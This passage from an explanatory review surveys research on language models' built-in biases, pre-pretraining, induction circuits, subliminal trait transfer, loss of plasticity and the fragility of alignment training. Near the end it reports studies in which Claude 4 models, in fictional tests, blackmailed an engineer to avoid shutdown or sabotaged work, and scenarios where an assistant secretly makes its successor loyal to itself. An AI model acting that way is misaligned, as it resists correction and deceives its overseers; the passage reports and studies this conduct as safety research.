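Fixed shuffling falls between these cases. It can be undone, but Bowers and Mitchell describe it as a different random language for each sentence length. Specifying a random order for every length up to 30 words takes about 1,400 bits, while "reverse the sentence" takes only a few. But 1,400 bits is very little compared with 100 million words of text, and an ideal learner would soon learn the orders. GPT-2 was still well behind after about eleven passes through the data. So complexity alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, although gradient descent is not an ideal learner and some sentence lengths are rare.

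In their April 2026 reply to commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald object that the Kallini study found every altered version harder than English, not just two. They also say a bias can suit language without being specific to it, since a preference for nearby information could help with many other tasks. They reject the idea that a useful model must fail on impossible languages, partly because it is not clear that people fail on them either. The study's results do point in the direction Futrell and Mahowald describe, but many of the gaps are small, as Bowers and Mitchell say. Others hold the stronger view that models do not distinguish possible from impossible languages at all. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), for example, cites a finding that models did not distinguish normal from reversed English.

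### From slow learning to a disfavoured language

Both sides infer a model's built-in biases from how easily it learns a language. This inference is risky even when the altered language contains no extra noise, because the alteration may change more than the property being studied.

Hunter found such a problem in the counting experiment. The control puts the marker next to the verb and the altered version puts it four words after it, so the two differ in distance as well as in counting. Human languages have many rules that link distant words, but these rules depend on phrases. Hunter proposes comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the verb's object. The counting rule would produce "He clean it with a big S red broom", and the phrase-based rule would produce "He clean it S with a big red broom". This control would still need care, because linguists disagree about where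 some phrases end.

Tokenisation causes another problem. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and the Kallini study rearranged these pieces rather than whole words. In normal English "lf" is easy to predict after "books" and "he", but shuffling can separate them, so some of the added difficulty comes from spelling rather than grammar. Ziv and colleagues rearranged whole words, which may partly explain their smaller gaps, though they also used different text and training settings. They argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't depend on such details. A better test would move whole words, build a new vocabulary for each version, and check that the ranking holds across several vocabularies. It would also use rules that take about equally long to state, and enough runs to measure the effect of chance.

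McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided many of these problems by inventing languages with six symbols and no words. They generated several independent streams of symbols. The control language plays the streams one after another, and the altered language takes one symbol from each in turn, like a dealer going round a table. With three streams, the nearest symbol that helps to predict the next is three places back. They call such a language *k*-antilocal if

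I(*W*; *C*ₙ) = 0 for every *n* ≤ *k*

where *W* is a symbol, *C*ₙ is the *n* symbols before it, and I is the information that one gives about the other. The two versions of each language contain the same symbols in a different order and are equally unpredictable overall.

They trained GPT-2 with *k* from 1 to 8, with three runs for each language. It came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on all of them, but it took longer on the altered versions, and the delay generally grew with *k*. So GPT-2 does have a locality bias, but here the bias affected only the speed of learning. Unlike the controls, the altered languages also contain dependencies that cross one another, which may be part of the difficulty.

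The bias may not be common to all transformers. McInnerney and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and it learned the altered languages as easily as the controls. They suspect GPT-2's bias comes from predicting text in order, though the two models also handle word position differently. If they are right, the bias depends on the training task as well as the network's layout.

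Larger models show smaller gaps in perplexity between altered English and its control. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and newer Llama and Qwen models on altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
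|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

For Llama, fully reversed English was even slightly easier than the control. Jia and colleagues attribute such results to scale, but size alone explains less than the table suggests. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed shuffling hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and the biggest differences are between families with different training data and vocabularies. The Llama and Qwen models had also been trained on at least 9 trillion tokens before the experiment began. Their results therefore show how easily a model already trained on English learns a distorted version of it, but we can learn little from them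 about the written architecture alone.

### Biases that nobody chose

Chemla and Nefdt argue that today's language models are not typical learners. Companies and universities have tried a vast number of designs, kept those that scored well on language tasks, and built on them. Chemla and Nefdt compare this process to natural selection. The process can give an architecture biases that suit language without any engineer intending them or knowing what they are.

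Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, offer some evidence that fits this account. They replaced a transformer's main non-linear steps with adjustable curves, tuned the curves to one kind of data, then froze them and trained new networks with them. On some small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, the tuned networks learned two to three times faster than standard ones. On natural language the gains were small. The standard design seems to suit language much better than arithmetic, as we would expect if researchers had selected it mostly for language. Many of the networks tuned for one algorithmic task did worse than the standard transformer on others.

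Kallini and Potts call for researchers to redesign models deliberately, until they separate possible from impossible languages more sharply. For example, limiting models' nearly perfect memory for earlier words might strengthen their preference for nearby information. But researchers would first have to agree on which bias they want. Although GPT-2's architecture is fully public, they still disagree about whether its difficulties reflect a preference for nearby information, a general preference for simple rules, or the way the experiments split words into tokens.

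## What a network inherits from earlier training

Engineers can change a network's starting structure without changing its code by training it on something else first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this called pre-pretraining, a short stage of training on an artificial language before ordinary pretraining on text. Their best artificial language, Shuffle-Dyck, consists only of 64 types of bracket. Every open bracket must eventually close, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Human languages also link words that are far apart, mostly in nested patterns and occasionally in crossing ones, and Hu and colleagues expected practice with such links to help.

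After training first on brackets, a model with about a billion weights reached the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens in total, including the brackets. For example, if 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text gave the same loss as 10,000 steps on text alone, the saving would be 1 − 6,500/10,000 = 35%. In smaller models, starting with random strings made the later loss worse, so not all extra training helps. Attention heads that formed during bracket training remained important for the model's grammar after it moved on to English.

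### An unreliable gain

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* that the 33% figure came from a single run. They tried four bracket languages with six European languages, two tokenisers and three model sizes, and ran each combination with three random seeds. For the smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations gained in all three runs, 6 lost in all three, and 22 gained in some runs and lost in others. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and gains were smaller with the tokeniser that splits numbers into separate digits.

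In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that a similar gain depended on the initial random weights of the comparison model. An earlier team had first trained a model on cellular automata, grids of symbols that change step by step according to a local rule. When Stern and colleagues repeated this with a 400-million-weight model, the extra training stage lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Reducing the spread of the random numbers in the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02 improved the comparison model by 9.0% without that stage. When both models started with the smaller spread, the advantage from the automata disappeared.

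With well-chosen initial weights, training first on brackets and automata still helped models that then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those that saw a billion. When this extra stage used part of a fixed computing budget, it never led to a lower loss than using the whole budget on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. Its best models, which started with material such as piano music or artificial grammars, needed only about 60% of the tokens to match an ordinary model's loss. But their scores on language tests did not improve, and starting with English Wikipedia lowered the loss much further.

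A network inherits much more from ordinary pretraining. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small language models learned to look more and more steps ahead in reasoning problems. Starting from random weights, one reached 23 steps and the other 35. They reached the same depths from pretrained weights with about 1/53 and 1/117 as much compute, respectively, not counting the compute used for pretraining.

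Such comparisons measure a head start but not its cause. The earlier stage may have left a computation that the next stage can use, or it may only have left the weights in a state from which gradient descent works better. Veitsman and colleagues found that the models that gained the most were also those whose weights changed least during language training, which fits either explanation.

### The induction circuit

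In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) identified what one network passed on to the next. They trained 12-layer transformers with 127 million weights in two stages. In the first, a "donor" model learned from English, German or Turkish text, from Shuffle-Dyck brackets, or from English sentences with each word replaced by its word class, such as "noun". They then replaced the donor's tokeniser, embeddings and output layer, which turns internal vectors into predictions, with new ones and trained the resulting model on fresh English text. A baseline model started from random weights and went through only the second stage.

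The table shows how far the best donor of each kind lowered perplexity compared with the baseline, after different amounts of second-stage text.

| First stage | 10 million words | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| German | 35% | 14% | 2% | not run |
| Turkish | 37% | 13% | 0% | not run |
| Word classes | 20% | 13% | 2% | not run |
| Brackets | 11% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

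Knowledge of English words cannot explain most of the early gain, since German and Turkish donors did nearly as well as English ones. Fittschen and colleagues suspected that the gain came from the induction circuit, which other researchers had described in 2021. This circuit continues repeated patterns. After "a b c a b", it predicts "c", because "c" followed "b" earlier.

It needs two kinds of attention head, in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the residual stream. The third position, which holds "c", then also carries the information that "c" comes after "b".

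| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Match with the current token, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | no |
| 2 | b | comes after a | no |
| 3 | c | comes after b | yes |
| 4 | a | comes after c | no |
| 5 (current) | b | comes after a | no |

An induction head in a later layer then compares the current token with these records. At position 5 the token is "b", so the head attends most strongly to position 3, whose record matches. It copies the token there, "c", towards the output. The circuit only checks whether tokens are the same, regardless of their meaning, so it can work with a completely new vocabulary.

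Fittschen and colleagues tested for induction heads by giving models 128 random tokens and then repeating the sequence. In the second half, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first half, which makes it easy to spot. They found induction heads in the English and word-class donors but not in the bracket donors. In one set of runs, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30%, while only the model built from it had induction heads. Most of that advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words of training, as the baseline formed its own induction heads.

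The donor also determined where the circuit formed. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random layers three times, with new embeddings, tokenisers and data orders, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. With an English donor, the induction heads common to all three runs were exactly those in the donor.

### Moving the circuit and building it by hand

To check whether the circuit caused the head start, Fittschen and colleagues moved parts of the English donor into a random network, a method they call grafting. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the donor with new random weights. The table gives the share of the donor's gain that each network achieved after 30 million words.

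| Parts | Grafted into a random network | Re-drawn at random in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and 6 circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| 6 circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |
| Whole donor | 100% | 0% |

The first MLP layer matters because it supplies a signal that is the same at every position, which previous-token heads need to look back exactly one place whatever the words are. The main previous-token head stopped working when the experimenters set that layer's output to zero, but it worked as well as before when they replaced the output with its average.

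The grafts include the six heads and the whole first layer, together about 8% of the model's weights, so they could have carried over more than the circuit. Re-drawing the first layer alone removed 70% of the gain. Fittschen and colleagues therefore built the circuit from scratch. They took measurements from the donor, such as which heads took part and how strongly they responded, but copied none of its weights.

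The previous-token head shows how this works. The network marks position by rotation. When a head compares two positions, it splits each of the two lists of numbers it uses into 32 pairs and turns every pair by an angle proportional to the position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. If the lists are otherwise the same everywhere, the strength of the match depends only on the distance Δ between the positions:

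match(Δ) = *A*₁cos(θ₁Δ − φ₁) + *A*₂cos(θ₂Δ − φ₂) + … + *A*₃₂cos(θ₃₂Δ − φ₃₂)

Here θ is the speed at which a pair turns, *A* is its strength and φ is an offset that the designer can choose. Fittschen and colleagues set φ equal to θ for the fast pairs. Each fast term then becomes *A*cos(θ(Δ − 1)), which is largest when Δ is 1. The slow pairs hardly change over short distances, so they can contribute a nearly constant negative amount, which the team set to cancel the fast terms at a distance of two. The match is then positive for the previous token, zero for the one before it and negative further back.

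With the other parts built in a similar way, the induction heads worked before any training. After 30 million words of training, the hand-built network had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline. Its improvement over the baseline was 102% of the donor's, and the small excess is within the variation between runs.

Researchers understood this part of the learned structure well enough to write it themselves, so premise 3 of the sceptical argument does not hold for it. But they had studied the induction circuit for five years, and it is unusually easy to specify because it contains no facts, skills or values. It also soon became redundant. After 300 million words of training, a tiny fraction of what commercial models are trained on, the English donor's lead had shrunk to about 1%. The circuits that researchers understand best may well be those that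 form early in nearly every language model, which designers have least need to install.

The head start was one that text would soon have provided anyway, which also helps explain why gains from pre-pretraining are unreliable and why Stern and colleagues found them only with small amounts of text. It does not explain the effect of brackets, because the bracket donors passed on no induction heads. Their smaller advantage still lasted longer and was the largest at 300 million words, and nobody has yet found what the donors passed on to produce it.

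A network can get worse at predicting brackets and still keep a circuit that also helps it predict text, as Fittschen's English donors did. Circuits may therefore have survived in the models that Stern and colleagues trained, even though these began to lose their skill at predicting brackets, automata or computer code as soon as they switched to ordinary text. Stern and colleagues took this loss as a sign that the useful biases were fading too. An inheritance can also do harm. Donors that had read only a million words of English raised perplexity by 27% after 10 million words of the second stage, and Fittschen and colleagues do not know why.

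### Subliminal learning

Inherited weights also affect what a network learns from a small dataset in fine-tuning. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, they asked this student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

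A version of Qwen with 7 billion weights originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and in up to 50.4% after fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model instructed to prefer wolves. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1. The effect also mostly disappeared when the test began with a different standing instruction from the one used in fine-tuning, such as "You are ChatGPT" instead of "You are Qwen".

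The size of the effect also depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a compact correction to add to them. The wolf figure rose from 20.8% to 50.4% with a larger correction, but fell when the correction was made larger still. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, they found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none when it trained all the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. A later study found transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the compact correction isn't strictly necessary.

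### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues found the effect between models with the same starting weights, but generally not between models with different ones. They also proved a theorem, summarised in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026). If teacher and student start with the same weights and the student takes one sufficiently small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, that step on average brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

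A simplified version of the proof is short. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For a given input, let *J* be a table of how much each output would change if each weight rose slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

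*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and the one that made the teacher is

*d* · *s* = η‖*Jd*‖²

This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) completes the argument by showing that the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by ‖*s*‖² − 2(*d* · *s*), so a small enough step with any overlap reduces the distance. This holds even if the inputs have no connection with wolves.

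The result is a square because *J* is the same for both models. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the overlap could be positive or negative. The theorem also covers only a single step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment in a small image network and found it weak but consistently positive throughout training (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*).

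Chauhan and Shah trained a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. It had 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no purpose. A second network, the student, started from the same random weights as the teacher and saw only visual noise. They trained it to match the teacher's three purposeless outputs and never trained its digit outputs. The student still recognised 54.3% of real handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

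They then raised the teacher's learning rate so that its weights moved further. At one setting the teacher was still 94.8% accurate, but the student fell to 10.4%, about chance. The teacher's three extra outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as before (1.79 bits against 1.84), but the student could no longer use it because its weights were no longer similar enough to the teacher's. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also reports experiments with a network of this kind that found no transfer without shared starting weights.

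### When teacher and student start differently

Larger networks do not follow this rule strictly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. As before, students learned from numbers produced by teachers that preferred a particular animal. Control students learned from numbers produced by models without the preference.

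| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, far more often than chance would predict. This rules out the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are required. But the effect was much stronger between copies of one pretrained model. Most of it disappeared between two Pythia models that began with identical random weights but read the same data in a different order. The structure left by pretraining therefore mattered more than the random starting weights. In the OLMo family, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and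 3.4 for the others.

Part of the weak transfer between different models may come from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random with the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a model with the teacher was no longer a consistent advantage, and preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This transfer is less surprising, because a teacher with a preference for bears can give "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text that never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss in a related version of the test, most of the transfer disappeared.

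The same experiments show that a student network's earlier training affects what it acquires from a teacher. Tang and colleagues saved copies of Pythia at different points in pretraining and used them as both teachers and students. A teacher based on a copy from step 2,000 passed its preference for bears to students from step 8,000 onwards. Later teachers had a stronger preference, but a student from step 2,000 acquired almost none of it. The code and training method were identical, but the younger network had not yet developed whatever a student needs.

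In a preliminary note from November 2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo used no teacher. They trained models to predict random numbers between 0 and 999, all equally likely, and left some of the numbers out of the loss. To choose which, they used the model's gradients to estimate how training on each number would shift its answer about its favourite animal. Leaving out the numbers chosen this way changed the answer. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those that shared a training recipe but had different random seeds. A developer who checks fine-tuning data for unwanted content could therefore read every line and still miss part of what a particular network will learn from it.

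## When earlier training makes new lessons hard to absorb

A network can pick up a preference that nobody meant to teach it through subliminal learning, but earlier training can also make it hard to teach a network something developers do intend. Plasticity is how readily a trained network can still learn something new. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measure it by fine-tuning a model on a task and then testing it on that task. A better score means the model was more plastic.

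Researchers have studied the loss of plasticity mostly outside language models. Image networks, for example, can become worse at learning new data after repeated rounds of training. Designers can reduce this problem without knowing what any weight represents. They can, for instance, shrink all the weights and add a little noise before each round, or reset the weights that contribute least.

### Four ways for training to fall short

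Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with other disappointing results. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot to turn down requests for help with fraud.

| Outcome | What the chatbot does afterwards | Where the problem shows up |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson is not learned | Still helps with fraud | Tests that resemble the training data |
| It displaces old knowledge | Declines, but is now worse at arithmetic | Tests of older abilities |
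| It is learned only in a narrow context | Declines in conversation, but commits fraud when it operates a company's software | Tests unlike the training data |
| It is easily undone | Declines until a customer fine-tunes it on recipes | Tests after further training |

Loss of plasticity, strictly defined, is only the failure to learn the new lesson. When new learning displaces old knowledge, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. These problems need different remedies. Smaller changes to the weights may reduce forgetting, but they won't help a network that learned its lesson too narrowly, which probably needs different examples.

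### When longer pretraining hurts

A rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens of pretraining text per weight. Developers now use far more, because extra text keeps improving the pretrained model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the improvement survives fine-tuning.

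Researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using whichever learning rate gave that copy the best results. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best before fine-tuning. Afterward, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

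When the same copies were fine-tuned to handle images, those with more pretraining scored higher on the image task but forgot more of what they had known. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, they lost more than the extra pretraining had added. So longer pretraining made this model forget more in both cases, but made the new task harder to learn only in the first.

Saved copies from a single run also differ in their learning rate, which developers lower as training goes on. To rule this out as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each. They first added random noise to the finished weights, without fine-tuning, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text.

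perplexity after the change = perplexity before the change + damage from the change

With more pretraining, the starting perplexity falls and the damage grows. At first, the starting perplexity falls faster than the damage grows, so more pretraining still helps the altered model. Later, the damage grows faster, and more pretraining makes the altered model worse. This turning point comes earlier when more noise is added.

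Fine-tuning on mathematics, computer code or question answering followed the same pattern when the learning rate was fixed. Springer and colleagues call the growing fragility "progressive sensitivity". A lower learning rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn.

The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because that is about 430 tokens per weight, and the smaller model began to decline at about 2,500. If that ratio determines when decline begins, the larger model would start to decline at around 17 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would decline at all.

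### Weight decay

Han and colleagues looked for a setting in pretraining that would keep models plastic. They chose weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = old weight − gradient step − (learning rate × decay × old weight)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual decay of 0.1, each weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. After 10,000 steps, a weight that the gradient never changed would shrink to 74% of its original size, or to 5% with a decay of 1.0. Under strong decay, weights therefore stay large only if the data keep pushing them up.

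Han and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table shows which of the decay values they tried gave the lowest loss after pretraining, and which gave the highest average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
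| Llama 2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that predicted text best was not the one that learned best afterwards, so a team that chose its pretrained model by loss alone, as is common, would have picked the wrong one. The benefit has a limit, because a decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining itself.

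Weight decay is a single number in the training code, and it affects how well a network will later learn tasks its developers haven't yet thought of. They can choose it without understanding how the network works inside, by pretraining a few models with different values, fine-tuning them and comparing the scores. Han and colleagues later examined their models and found, among other things, that strong decay made categories easier to separate in the models' internal representations, but they didn't need to know this to choose the decay.

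This is a counterexample to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, which holds that nobody can fit a structure to a purpose without being able to read the structure. But the purpose here is very general. Higher decay helped with medical questions, common sense and safety training, and a model that developers can easily retrain is presumably easy for others to retrain too. The best decay value also fell as pretraining got longer. Han and colleagues stopped at 140 tokens per weight, so commercial models trained for ten times as long may gain much less from higher decay.

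### Elasticity

Developers also fine-tune models to hold certain values, for instance to be honest or to decline dangerous requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that this alignment training is fragile because language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behaviour it had after pretraining.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset, saved a copy after each third of the data, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained the earliest copy on the latest copy's answers, which they call forward alignment, and the latest copy on the earliest copy's answers, which they call inverse alignment. The table shows the training loss in each direction.

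| Dataset | Direction | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Inverse | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.234 |
| | Forward | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.259 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | Inverse | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.239 |
| | Forward | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.290 |
| Safe answers | Inverse | 0.285 | 0.246 | 0.228 |
| | Forward | 0.288 | 0.261 | 0.271 |

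The loss was lower in the inverse direction every time, including in 18 further comparisons between neighbouring copies. Ji and colleagues conclude that going back is easier than going forward. The evidence is indirect because the two directions use different texts, and the earliest copy's answers may be easier for any model to predict. For safe answers, which are closest to what people usually mean by values, the smallest gap was only about 1%.

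In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better before the second round of training but worse after it. Scores dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

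Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing files. A model that gives the next token a probability *p* can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. If a model of limited size has to compress several datasets at once, it achieves the smallest total by fitting the largest dataset best. Suppose the pretraining data are *k* times larger than the alignment data, and someone adds a small third dataset. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the fit to the alignment data then worsens about *k* times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

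size of dataset × change in fit = the same for both datasets

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data, its influence on the model would be about 10,000 times harder to dislodge.

The theorem treats all the data as one pool, but developers train on pretraining data first and alignment data afterwards, and the order can matter a great deal. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. In theory, good behaviour learned from more examples should be harder to undo, but in the experiment with opposites, models trained on more good examples lost their good behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that more alignment training had moved the models further from their pretrained state, so the pull back towards it was stronger.

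Later work partly supports the idea. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They picked the examples either at random or by the size of their gradient, meaning how strongly each one would change the weights. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of attempts to get harmful answers from a version of Qwen succeeded. Afterwards, the rate was 12.7% with random examples, 18.4% with the largest gradients and 5.8% with moderate ones. The examples with large gradients also left the model's outputs closer to those of the original pretrained model, as elasticity predicts.

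Those examples had nothing to do with safety, however. Most were tasks, such as sorting items into categories, that called for very short answers where the safety-trained model would have given long ones. Bach and colleagues compared the direction of each example's gradient with the direction back to the pretrained weights and found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in the last layer and none in the middle layers. A change of format may therefore be enough to weaken a value, even if the model has no special tendency to revert to its pretrained state.

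### Pretraining text about AI

If pretraining has a lasting influence on values, then text about AI in the pretraining data could affect how a model behaves as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's data. For two others, they added artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, that made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and choosing badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

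They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option before any post-training.

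| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect compared with training on no documents about AI, and the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Training on stories of badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over.

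All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AI picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model first trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

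The effect of the documents' timing is hard to explain by the amount of data alone. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining led to 15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% from adding eleven times as many throughout pretraining. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect.

So text about AI can leave dispositions that outlast ordinary post-training, but this post-training was not a hard test of whether they last. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic content, whereas the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. The models also only had to pick one of two options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

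### Which alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in Anthropic's commercial models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged work to reach a goal. The researchers considered whether some part of post-training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the scenarios had the model operating tools such as email. They think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

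They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over three scenarios.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
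| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation did surprisingly little. Examples with explicit ethical reasoning did much more. Conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with about 1/28 as many tokens, even though the AI takes no action in them. The quality of the answers also made a large difference. Misbehaviour stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

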